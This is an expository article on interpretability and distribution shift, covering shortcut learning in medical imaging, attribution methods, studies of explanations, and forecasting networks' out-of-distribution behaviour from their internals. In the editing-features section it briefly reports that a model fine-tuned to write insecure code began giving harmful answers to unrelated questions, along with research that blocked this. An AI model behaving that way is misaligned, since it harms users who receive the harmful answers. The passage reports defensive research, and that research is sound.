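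The rule described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

An ordinary test can't detect this problem. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die without it. On held-out patients, a model that predicts 5% looks accurate and one that predicts 20% looks badly wrong, because doctors sent those patients to intensive care too. The harm begins only when a hospital uses the 5% prediction to send these patients home. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model is right for a health insurer but needs repair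 before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

The project's researchers knew how to correct a neural network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M, an additive model with some terms that combine two inputs, to 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early and aggressive care explains those too. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the earlier project missed the chest-pain pattern because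 its rule-learning system had produced no rule about chest pain.

The curves also revealed a fault in the data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had coded every normal rate as zero. A hospital that entered the actual rates for patients in the normal range would give the model values that never occurred in training.

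Correcting an additive model by hand is simple. Each term adds to the logarithm of the odds. If a patient's predicted risk is 10% without the asthma term, and that term subtracts 0.4, the prediction falls to 6.9%. An expert can delete the term, which returns the prediction to 10%, or change it to add 0.4, which raises the prediction to 14.2%. Caruana and colleagues centre each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average log-odds.

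The data mostly show how patients with asthma fare under aggressive treatment, so the expert can't use them to work out how much to add. The number has to come from medical judgement, because withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. The edited model will also score slightly worse on the original test set, where the pattern still holds. The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous pattern, but Caruana and colleagues report no trial of an edited model, so we don't know how much harm the correction would prevent.

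Reading every term is also practical only for small models. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, while a second model in the same paper, which predicted hospital readmission, had more than 4,000. For the second model, the researchers looked at three patients' predictions and examined only the six terms that added most to each patient's risk.

### How attribution methods work

An opaque model has no curves to read, so people use attribution methods, which divide a single prediction among its inputs. One common choice is the Shapley value, which can divide a prediction among inputs just as it divides a loss of accuracy among causes. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S have this patient's values and the rest take values from other patients' records. The attribution of input i is then

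φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)].

Averaging over orders matters when one input can substitute for another. Suppose a model flags every patient who has the scanner mark or the clinical sign, and one patient has both. Deleting either input alone doesn't change the model's output, so a test that deleted inputs one at a time would give both a score of zero. Shapley values can instead be calculated by starting from patients who have neither input and adding the two in each possible order. The first input added gets all the credit, and each comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so software usually samples some of them.

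The original scanner model gives a patient with the mark but without the sign an 83% probability of disease. On the log-odds scale, the mark contributes +2.94 and the missing sign −1.39, for a total of about 1.56. Anyone who saw these numbers for a few patients would notice that the mark determines the model's answer. The numbers don't show whether the mark will predict the disease at another hospital, which depends on that hospital.

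For images, the result is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. This can miss important pixels, because a model that is already certain may hardly respond to slight changes. Integrated gradients instead starts from a reference image x′, changes it gradually into the real image x, and adds up the effects along the way:

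attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the path from x′ to x).

Expected gradients, a further refinement, averages the result over many reference images so that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of one.

### X-ray models for COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative images all came from one American hospital. A network could therefore label every training image correctly just by recognizing which source it came from.

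The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Training on Spanish images didn't solve the problem, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region. Using simpler models didn't solve it either.

Saliency maps from expected gradients sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image borders and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. About four of these had a larger effect than the letters on the negative image, and none did on the positive image.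 Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the predicted odds sharply.

These numbers describe single images, but the swaps are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they tested the effect of changing the suspected input. The heatmaps helped suggest what to change, though DeGrave and colleagues already had good reason to suspect differences between the sources before they looked at any.

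DeGrave and colleagues also point out a weakness in testing networks on data from outside hospitals. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, and they recommend inspecting networks before any clinical use, in addition to outside tests.

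### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone detect a shortcut without knowing what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding an artificial signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In the sound models they trained for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time.

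When the tag or stripes were visible, the saliency maps highlighted them, even for sound models that ignored them. On a scale where 1 means that a map picks out exactly the tag, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the dog model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't, so a person using these maps would have wrongly concluded that the second model relied on the tag. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur in any model.

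The researchers also compared maps from sound and faulty models for images without the signal, because an unsuspecting inspector might have only such maps. They conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their measurements support this less clearly, since for three of the four methods the maps from the sound and faulty models were only weakly similar by the paper's own scale. However, an inspector normally has one model and nothing to compare it with.

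Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
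|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on something the user names, such as stripes. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation made participants more cautious, lowering the model's median rating from 4 to 3, but none led them to reject it.

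In reply to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and offers a way to compare explanation methods on this task. Even if a heatmap contains enough information to distinguish a faulty model from a sound one, a person still has to notice that information.

Another option is to inspect the data before training a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can distinguish positive from negative cases better than chance, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.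 It can detect differences that a heatmap shows poorly, but someone has to think of each property in advance.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have hoped that doctors will catch a model's mistakes if they can see its reasons. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

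| | Change in diagnostic accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without a model. When the model was biased, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model. For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps clearly highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density reveals a patient's age.

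Lack of preparation may explain part of the result. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of participants didn't know a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. In the dog-breed study, though, a warning was enough only when people also had concept scores.

More recent evidence gives little reason to expect better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, found a low risk of bias in only eight (15.7%) of the studies it assessed. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised this to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people who weren't medical experts preferred explanations that showed how an image would have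 to change for the model to give a different answer. These explanations increased their understanding and trust, but greater trust is harmful if the model is wrong.

Inspection has therefore worked best for model builders and researchers with time to investigate. A doctor examining one patient sees one heatmap, often can't experiment on the model, and still has to decide what to do.

### Dropping an input or marking a region

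Once a builder finds a shortcut, the simplest fix is to remove the input it relies on. In the scanner example, this lowers accuracy by 15 points at the training hospital and raises it by 30 points elsewhere. A builder who judged the fix by the ordinary test set, which comes from the training hospital, would therefore undo it.

Deleting an input's term from an additive model without retraining leaves the other curves as they were. If a builder instead removes asthma from the pneumonia model's inputs and retrains it, related inputs such as wheezing can take over part of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves change when someone adds or removes a correlated input.

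In an image, the shortcut has no column of its own. The builder can instead mark the pixels the model should ignore and penalise it for responding to them. Ross and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 under the name "Right for the Right Reasons". Training minimises a quantity of the form

error + λ · Σ over marked pixels i of (∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong enough, small changes to the marked pixels no longer affect the output. Somebody has to draw the marks, often an expert, and the method works only if the shortcut stays inside them. That would have been difficult for the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied, since most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

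Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to avoid the work of marking images. Their method trains a network on ordinary images and on copies with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network. The method also pushes the network's heatmap towards a guide that shows which parts of the image the network should use. By default, the guide is just a greyscale copy of the image.

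The researchers trained networks on each of four photograph collections and tested them on the other three. Across the 12 pairs, accuracy averaged 61.5% with ordinary training and 65.9% with the new method, which did better on 11 pairs. On familiar data, the new method's accuracy ranged from 1.1 points lower to 2.6 points higher than ordinary training's, and training took about 16% longer. The paper also compares the method with others, but for two of these, several results are identical to the last digit when the training and test collections are swapped, which suggests a copying error.

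Guides labelled by people still worked better than greyscale ones. Networks trained on one of the collections averaged 36.9% accuracy on the other three with ordinary training, 41.3% with greyscale guides and 47.5% with human-labelled guides. A greyscale copy also does not show which bright objects are irrelevant, so on an X-ray it could direct a network towards a white scanner mark. Chen and colleagues removed the guides and the misleading copies separately only in tests on familiar data, so it is unclear how much the guides contributed to the gain on new collections.

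### Reweighting groups and refitting the last layer

A builder can also change which cases count most in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training data by outcome and shortcut, and minimises the error in whichever group has the highest:

max over groups g of (average loss in g).

The scanner example has four groups: patients with and without the disease, each with and without the mark. The mark rule is right for everyone in the two large groups and wrong for everyone in the two small ones, so its accuracy in the worst group is 0%. The sign rule is 80% accurate in all four groups, so group DRO would select it.

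Weighting all four groups equally has a similar effect, because the mark then agrees with the diagnosis only half the time. But the model then depends heavily on a few patients. The 5% whose mark conflicts with their diagnosis each get a weight of 10, compared with about 0.53 for the others. This reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 training patients to 1,900.

Both methods require a record of which patients have the mark. Without one, builders can first train an ordinary model and see which patients it misdiagnoses. If the model follows the mark, these are the patients whose mark conflicts with their diagnosis, and builders can give them more weight when training a second model. However, patients whose recorded diagnosis is wrong also look misdiagnosed, so they would get more weight too.

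*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to represent two images similarly if they have the same label but the ordinary model gave them different predictions. On a collection of face photographs, this raised accuracy in the worst group to 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for an earlier method that also used no group labels. Across four benchmarks, it came within 0.9 points of group DRO with full group labels.

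These methods need at least a few training cases in which the shortcut predicts the wrong outcome. The first COVID-19 dataset had none, so no weighting could have separated the disease from the source, and the only remedy was to collect different data.

Refitting the last layer needs fewer balanced cases than retraining a whole network. The builder keeps the earlier layers, which produce the features, and fits new weights for those features on a small dataset in which the shortcut is unrelated to the outcome. The main network in the COVID-19 study passes 1,024 features to its last layer, so a yes-or-no prediction requires fitting only about a thousand weights. In the scanner example, the mark's feature would get a weight near zero.

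This works only if the earlier layers already represent the real signs of disease and the data used to fit the new last layer is balanced. DeGrave and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a network trained on everyday photographs, but they used the original COVID-19 data. The resulting model did no better at new hospitals than the full network.

### When a second shortcut takes over

Removing one shortcut can make a model worse if another remains. Suppose the training hospital also prints a ward label on each image, and the label agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases there but is unrelated to it elsewhere. The mark still agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases at the training hospital, and the clinical sign agrees with it in 80% of cases everywhere. The errors of all three are independent.

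| Inputs | Accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mark, label and sign | 96.7% | 65% |
| Label and sign | 90% | 50% |
| Sign | 80% | 80% |

When the model has all three inputs, any two outweigh the third, so its prediction follows the majority. At another hospital, the mark and the label disagree half of the time, and the sign then determines the prediction. After the builder removes the mark, the label always outweighs the sign, and the model does no better than chance at other hospitals. Removing the first shortcut lowers accuracy by 6.7 points at the training hospital and by 15 points at the others.

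After this repair, an attribution method would correctly show that the mark no longer matters. To find out whether the model has improved, the builder has to test it again at an outside hospital and check which inputs now determine its answers.

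## Forecasting a neural network's behaviour on new data from its internals

A builder who removes a scanner mark from a model's inputs has to test the model again at an outside hospital. Some researchers hope to predict the result of such a test by looking inside the network. If we knew that a network detects the mark and bases its answer on it, we could predict, without testing, that it would do no better than chance at hospitals where the mark is unrelated to the disease.

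Elhage and colleagues expressed this hope for language models in 2021, in a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and suggested that it might even reveal safety problems in models that did not exist yet.

Researchers can try to predict which rule a network will follow on new inputs before any arrive. They can also wait for the inputs and, without knowing the right answers, try to predict which of the network's answers are wrong. They have had some success with both, but disagree about what to look for inside the network.

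### Reading and changing activations

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A language model produces one list per layer for each token (a word or part of a word).

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations h, usually with the formula

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability. To predict whether a language model's answers are right, a builder collects activations from prompts with known answers, labels each one right or wrong, and fits w and b. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The classifier that Luu and Tuchinov trained to recognise types of MRI scan was a probe.

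Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve a different problem, which is that single neurons can be hard to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as

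ĥ = Wz + b.

Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that make it large. GPT-2 Small, an old language model, has 768 activations per token at each layer, and an autoencoder for it might have 24,576 features.

Researchers test whether a network uses certain activations by changing them as the network runs and observing the output. In an ablation, they replace the activations with something uninformative, such as an average. In an interchange intervention, they replace some of the activations with those the network produces on another input. Suppose a layer has two activations, and researchers think that only the first carries a certain variable. One input gives (3, 1) and another gives (−2, 5). They run the network on the first input but change the layer's activations to (−2, 1). If the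 output changes as it should when the variable takes its value from the second input, the network uses the first activation for that variable.

In a real network, a variable is usually spread over many activations, so researchers copy a combination of them:

h(new) = h(base) − P h(base) + P h(source),

where P keeps only the part of the activations that carries the variable. A method called distributed alignment search finds P by adjusting it until the swaps change the output as expected as often as possible.

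### Predicting which answers are wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such swaps to predict when a language model's answers would be wrong. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on five tasks: identifying which of two people a sentence refers to, judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction in a task built around Harry Potter. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows for the task with two people.

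1. Start from an account of how the network solves the task. A typical prompt is "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". On this account, the network works out whether the answer is the first name or the second, and then copies that name.
2. Use familiar prompts to find the part of the activations that carries "first" or "second".
3. Run the network on a new prompt, for example one with names from another language, and record that part of its activations.
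4. Copy it into k familiar prompts that the network answers correctly. If the answer to the new prompt was the second name, the network should now continue the prompt about Mary and John with "John".
5. Score the new answer by the share of the k prompts in which the swap has the expected effect:

score = (1/k) · Σ [output after the swap = expected output].

A high score suggests that the network computed the usual variable for the new prompt. A low score suggests that it reached its answer in some other way, and Huang and colleagues assume that such answers are more likely to be wrong. Researchers don't need to know the right answer to the new prompt, because they can work out the expected output from the network's own answer. But the method may then miss an error in which the network works as usual except that it computes the wrong value, such as "first" instead of "second".

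The researchers compared this method with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and with a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt. They altered the prompts in ways that lowered the model's accuracy, then measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUCs for the best version of each method on familiar and altered prompts.

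| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy | Model's own probability | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Prices, another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
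| Harry Potter, rephrased template | 97% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The probe beat counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts in three of these four tasks, but it lost much of its accuracy on altered prompts in all four. Someone who chose a method by its score on familiar prompts would often have chosen the probe, just as a developer who chose a model by its test score would have chosen one that relied on the scanner mark.

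Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC across all ten altered settings by 13.84% compared with earlier methods, and was the best method in eight of them. Many parts of the activations predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did so on altered ones, and those few were mostly the parts that affected the answer when the researchers intervened on them. When the names were in another language, for instance, a probe trained on the activations that carried the variable scored 0.81, while one trained on the remaining activations scored 0.54.

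The advantage was much larger when the researchers knew how the network solved the task. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, they knew only how the network handles the multiple-choice format, and the gain over the model's own probability was just 0.04. The method needs about k runs of the network for every answer it checks. A version that needs less computation reads the variable's value with a classifier and uses the classifier's confidence, but it generally did worse.

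This is good evidence that knowing what a network computes can help identify its errors when the data shifts. The method requires running the network on each new input, though, so a builder can use it to flag particular answers that may be wrong but not to predict how well the network will do at a new site.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

A builder who wants to know before deployment needs to predict the network's behaviour from familiar data alone. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, two rules gave the same answers:

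- Counting: accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: accept it if, in addition, no point in the string has more closing brackets than opening ones before it.

The researchers left out strings such as "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that one rule accepts and the other rejects. Most networks fell into two groups, one close to each rule. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and here we know exactly what the competing rules are.

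To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads. An attention head sets how much weight the network gives to each earlier token when it processes the current one. The researchers recorded these weights at the end of each familiar string, where the network gives its answer. Some heads gave clearly different weights to positions that break the nesting rule and positions that don't. In "())(", for example, only the third position breaks the rule, because by then the string has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings.

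This was true among two-layer and three-layer networks separately, and the attention patterns added information beyond the training settings. Single-layer networks had no such heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues then removed the patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. The result depended on the kind of head:

- Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to the positions that break the nesting rule. Removing the patterns from networks with these heads made them follow the rule less often on new strings.
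- Sign-matching heads give more weight to those positions only if the string as a whole ends with too many closing brackets. All the new strings end with equal numbers, so these heads usually gave more weight to the other positions. Removing the patterns from networks with these heads made them follow the nesting rule *more* often.

Among networks with heads that tracked the nesting rule, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both. So the most common evidence that a network had learned the nesting rule was a type of head that interfered with that rule.

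A second experiment used 79 small language models trained to turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for a sentence like "The unicorn that can swim does move". Models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were much more likely to apply the main-clause rule to new ones. But removing that head's attention pattern hardly changed the models' behaviour.

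The bracket networks also show that a network's behaviour on familiar data may not reveal the rule it will apply to new data. Some single-layer networks classified the new strings only by whether they began with an opening bracket. On familiar strings, that rule would be right only 75% of the time, since it accepts half of the strings it should reject. The networks were at least 99% accurate on those strings, so they must have been doing something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

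### Does the evidence have to be causal?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a network uses to produce its answers can reliably predict how it will behave. But Li and colleagues found predictive signals that the network doesn't use, or that work against the behaviour they predict. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without claiming that hair colour affects pain.

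The two teams disagree partly because they compared different things. Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one network. If the network normally gets the right answer by computing a certain variable, then there is a direct reason to expect an error when it doesn't compute that variable. Li and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same task. An attention pattern that tends to develop alongside a rule can show which networks learned the rule, even if they don't use the pattern to apply it.

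Both studies also found that a causal test on familiar data isn't enough to predict behaviour on new data. When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on new strings changed a lot. Across the networks, the two effects had a correlation of 0.24. A network may have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar data but fail on new data. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Their main method partly avoids this problem by taking activations from the new prompt itself.

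For a builder with one network, the causal approach is safer. Finding a correlation like the one between attention heads and nesting requires training many similar networks and testing them on new data, and a builder who has that data can test her own network on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be harder to apply to large models, where single attention heads matter less and nobody knows the competing rules in advance.

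### Labelling ten new cases instead

Any such forecast should be compared with simply testing the model on a few labelled examples of the new data. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, trained language models that did about equally well on familiar data but differently on new data, and tried to rank them using ten new examples. On three artificial tasks, ranking a pair of models by their accuracy on the ten examples gave the correct order 90% to 95% of the time. The best scores based on attribution, which measured how much the models relied on particular words, were right 93% to 95% of the time. To design those scores, the researchers had to know in advance which words mattered.

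Ten labelled cases are enough to pick the better model only when the models differ a lot in accuracy. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 50%, and their errors are independent, the better one will come out ahead on ten cases about 98% of the time, with ties split evenly. If their accuracies are 85% and 80%, that falls to 61%. Examining the networks' internals would be most useful for these close comparisons, and for new conditions where nobody can collect cases yet.

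### When features change their meaning

Interpretability tools can also fail on new data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a case study by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which a feature for refusing harmful requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Anyone using that feature to predict refusals would therefore have to recheck it on each kind of text.

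Some of the evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail on new distributions comes from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who tested whether probes work better on autoencoder features than on ordinary activations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* reports that the features showed more promise when training examples were few or labels were corrupted, and that they may help people find mislabelled data. Smith and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, also found that autoencoder features did worse than ordinary activations on out-of-distribution data. Breaking activations into readable features can therefore make a forecast easier to understand but less accurate.

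Training data can leave the meaning of a feature open. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a network that translates from English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for these sentences could represent "doctor" or "man". If it represents "doctor", the network is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "man", the network is only expressing the person's gender. No sentence like those in the training data can distinguish the two readings, but they lead to opposite forecasts for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor.

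Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly because they misread the results from an early image network. Neurons in its last layer seemed to mix unrelated concepts, which convinced many researchers. Cammarata attributes this apparent mixing to faults in the network's design and to weak tools, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements. If this holds for large language models, researchers could study neurons directly and wouldn't need an autoencoder that might fail on new data. They would still have to check that each neuron keeps its meaning on new data, because if the training data doesn't separate doctors from men, a neuron could represent either.

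### Realigning a sparse autoencoder

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why autoencoders fail on new data. A network's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. An autoencoder trained on familiar data learns to rebuild activations along those directions, but new inputs can produce activations that vary along other directions.

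Suppose all activations for familiar inputs lie along one direction, and for new inputs this direction turns by an angle θ. An autoencoder that can only reconstruct the old direction then loses a fraction sin²θ of the activations' squared length, which is 3% at 10 degrees, 25% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees.

For several directions at once, Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch by a "faithfulness gap",

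Δ = ‖Π(new) − Π(autoencoder)‖,

where each Π projects activations onto one set of main directions. They prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of Δ². In a small artificial network, both the gap and the reconstruction error grew steadily as the researchers moved the inputs further from the training data.

The proposed remedy rotates the autoencoder's features towards the main directions of the new activations, then refits the decoder to rebuild those activations as accurately as possible. This requires about 2,000 new activations but no labels, and takes less than three seconds for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Retraining the autoencoder took hours.

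To test whether the explanations had become more faithful, the researchers removed the 32 features that appeared most important for a prediction and measured how much the model's output score fell. A larger fall means the explanation had identified features that matter. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small using a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, on prompts designed to make language models state falsehoods.

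| | Faithfulness gap | Fall in output score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The complete method worked best, but the results in the table are also evidence against the theory behind it. Rotation alone closed the gap entirely but made the explanations much less faithful. The explanations became more faithful with refitting alone, even though most of the gap remained. The gap measures how much of the activations an autoencoder could rebuild, which is evidently not the same as how well its features explain the model's output.

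The gain was also tiny on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, where the drop in output score increased from 0.789 to 0.794. The experiments on language models compare methods only on shifted data, so they don't show how much faithfulness the original autoencoders had lost.

The remedy is also limited for forecasting because a builder needs inputs from the new setting before she can realign the autoencoder. Realignment leaves each feature active on the same inputs but changes its effect on the reconstructed activations, so its old label may no longer fit. In one example, the three most important features for predicting the word "American" counted against nationality words before realignment and in favour of them afterwards.

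### Editing features to change how a network generalises

If researchers can identify the feature behind a shortcut, they may be able to switch it off instead of just predicting the failure. Marks and colleagues (2024) tried this with a classifier that predicted a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data, gender and profession always went together. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that influenced the classifier, judged which ones concerned gender, and removed their effect. The edited classifier relied much less on gender when tested on biographies in which gender and profession no longer went together.

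Unlike reweighting or refitting the last layer on balanced data, this approach needs no training cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Instead, a person judges which features are relevant. Editing might therefore have helped with the first COVID-19 dataset, which contained no such cases, if the network had separate features for the disease and the source of the image.

Training a language model further on a narrow task can cause unwanted behaviour outside that task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) identified directions in the activations that represented unwanted concepts and blocked them during the further training, so that the model had to learn the task without them. The resulting models gave fewer harmful answers outside the task, without any change to the training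 data.

An older design, the concept bottleneck model, is easier to edit because it first predicts concepts that experts have named, then predicts the outcome from them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a study of knee X-rays by Koh and colleagues in which predictions improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts. But someone has to label the concepts for training, and the concepts often don't transfer to another task or even another dataset.

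Editing a feature is less reliable when nobody has checked what else the feature does. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and different features can appear to control the same behaviour. An edit therefore needs to be tested on outside data, like any other repair.

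### Standards for forecasts, and what laboratories now expect

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes three standards for claims about a network's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on slightly different inputs. And it should be predictive, stating in advance what the network will do under new conditions. The paper rates four families of methods:

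| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute. Li and colleagues did predict behaviour from attention patterns, at least in small networks. Probes seem less dependable than the table suggests, since Huang and colleagues found that probes lost much of their accuracy when only the wording or format of a prompt changed. The standards are still useful to people building a network. Before relying on an explanation of it, they can write down what the explanation implies for an untried kind of input, and then test it.

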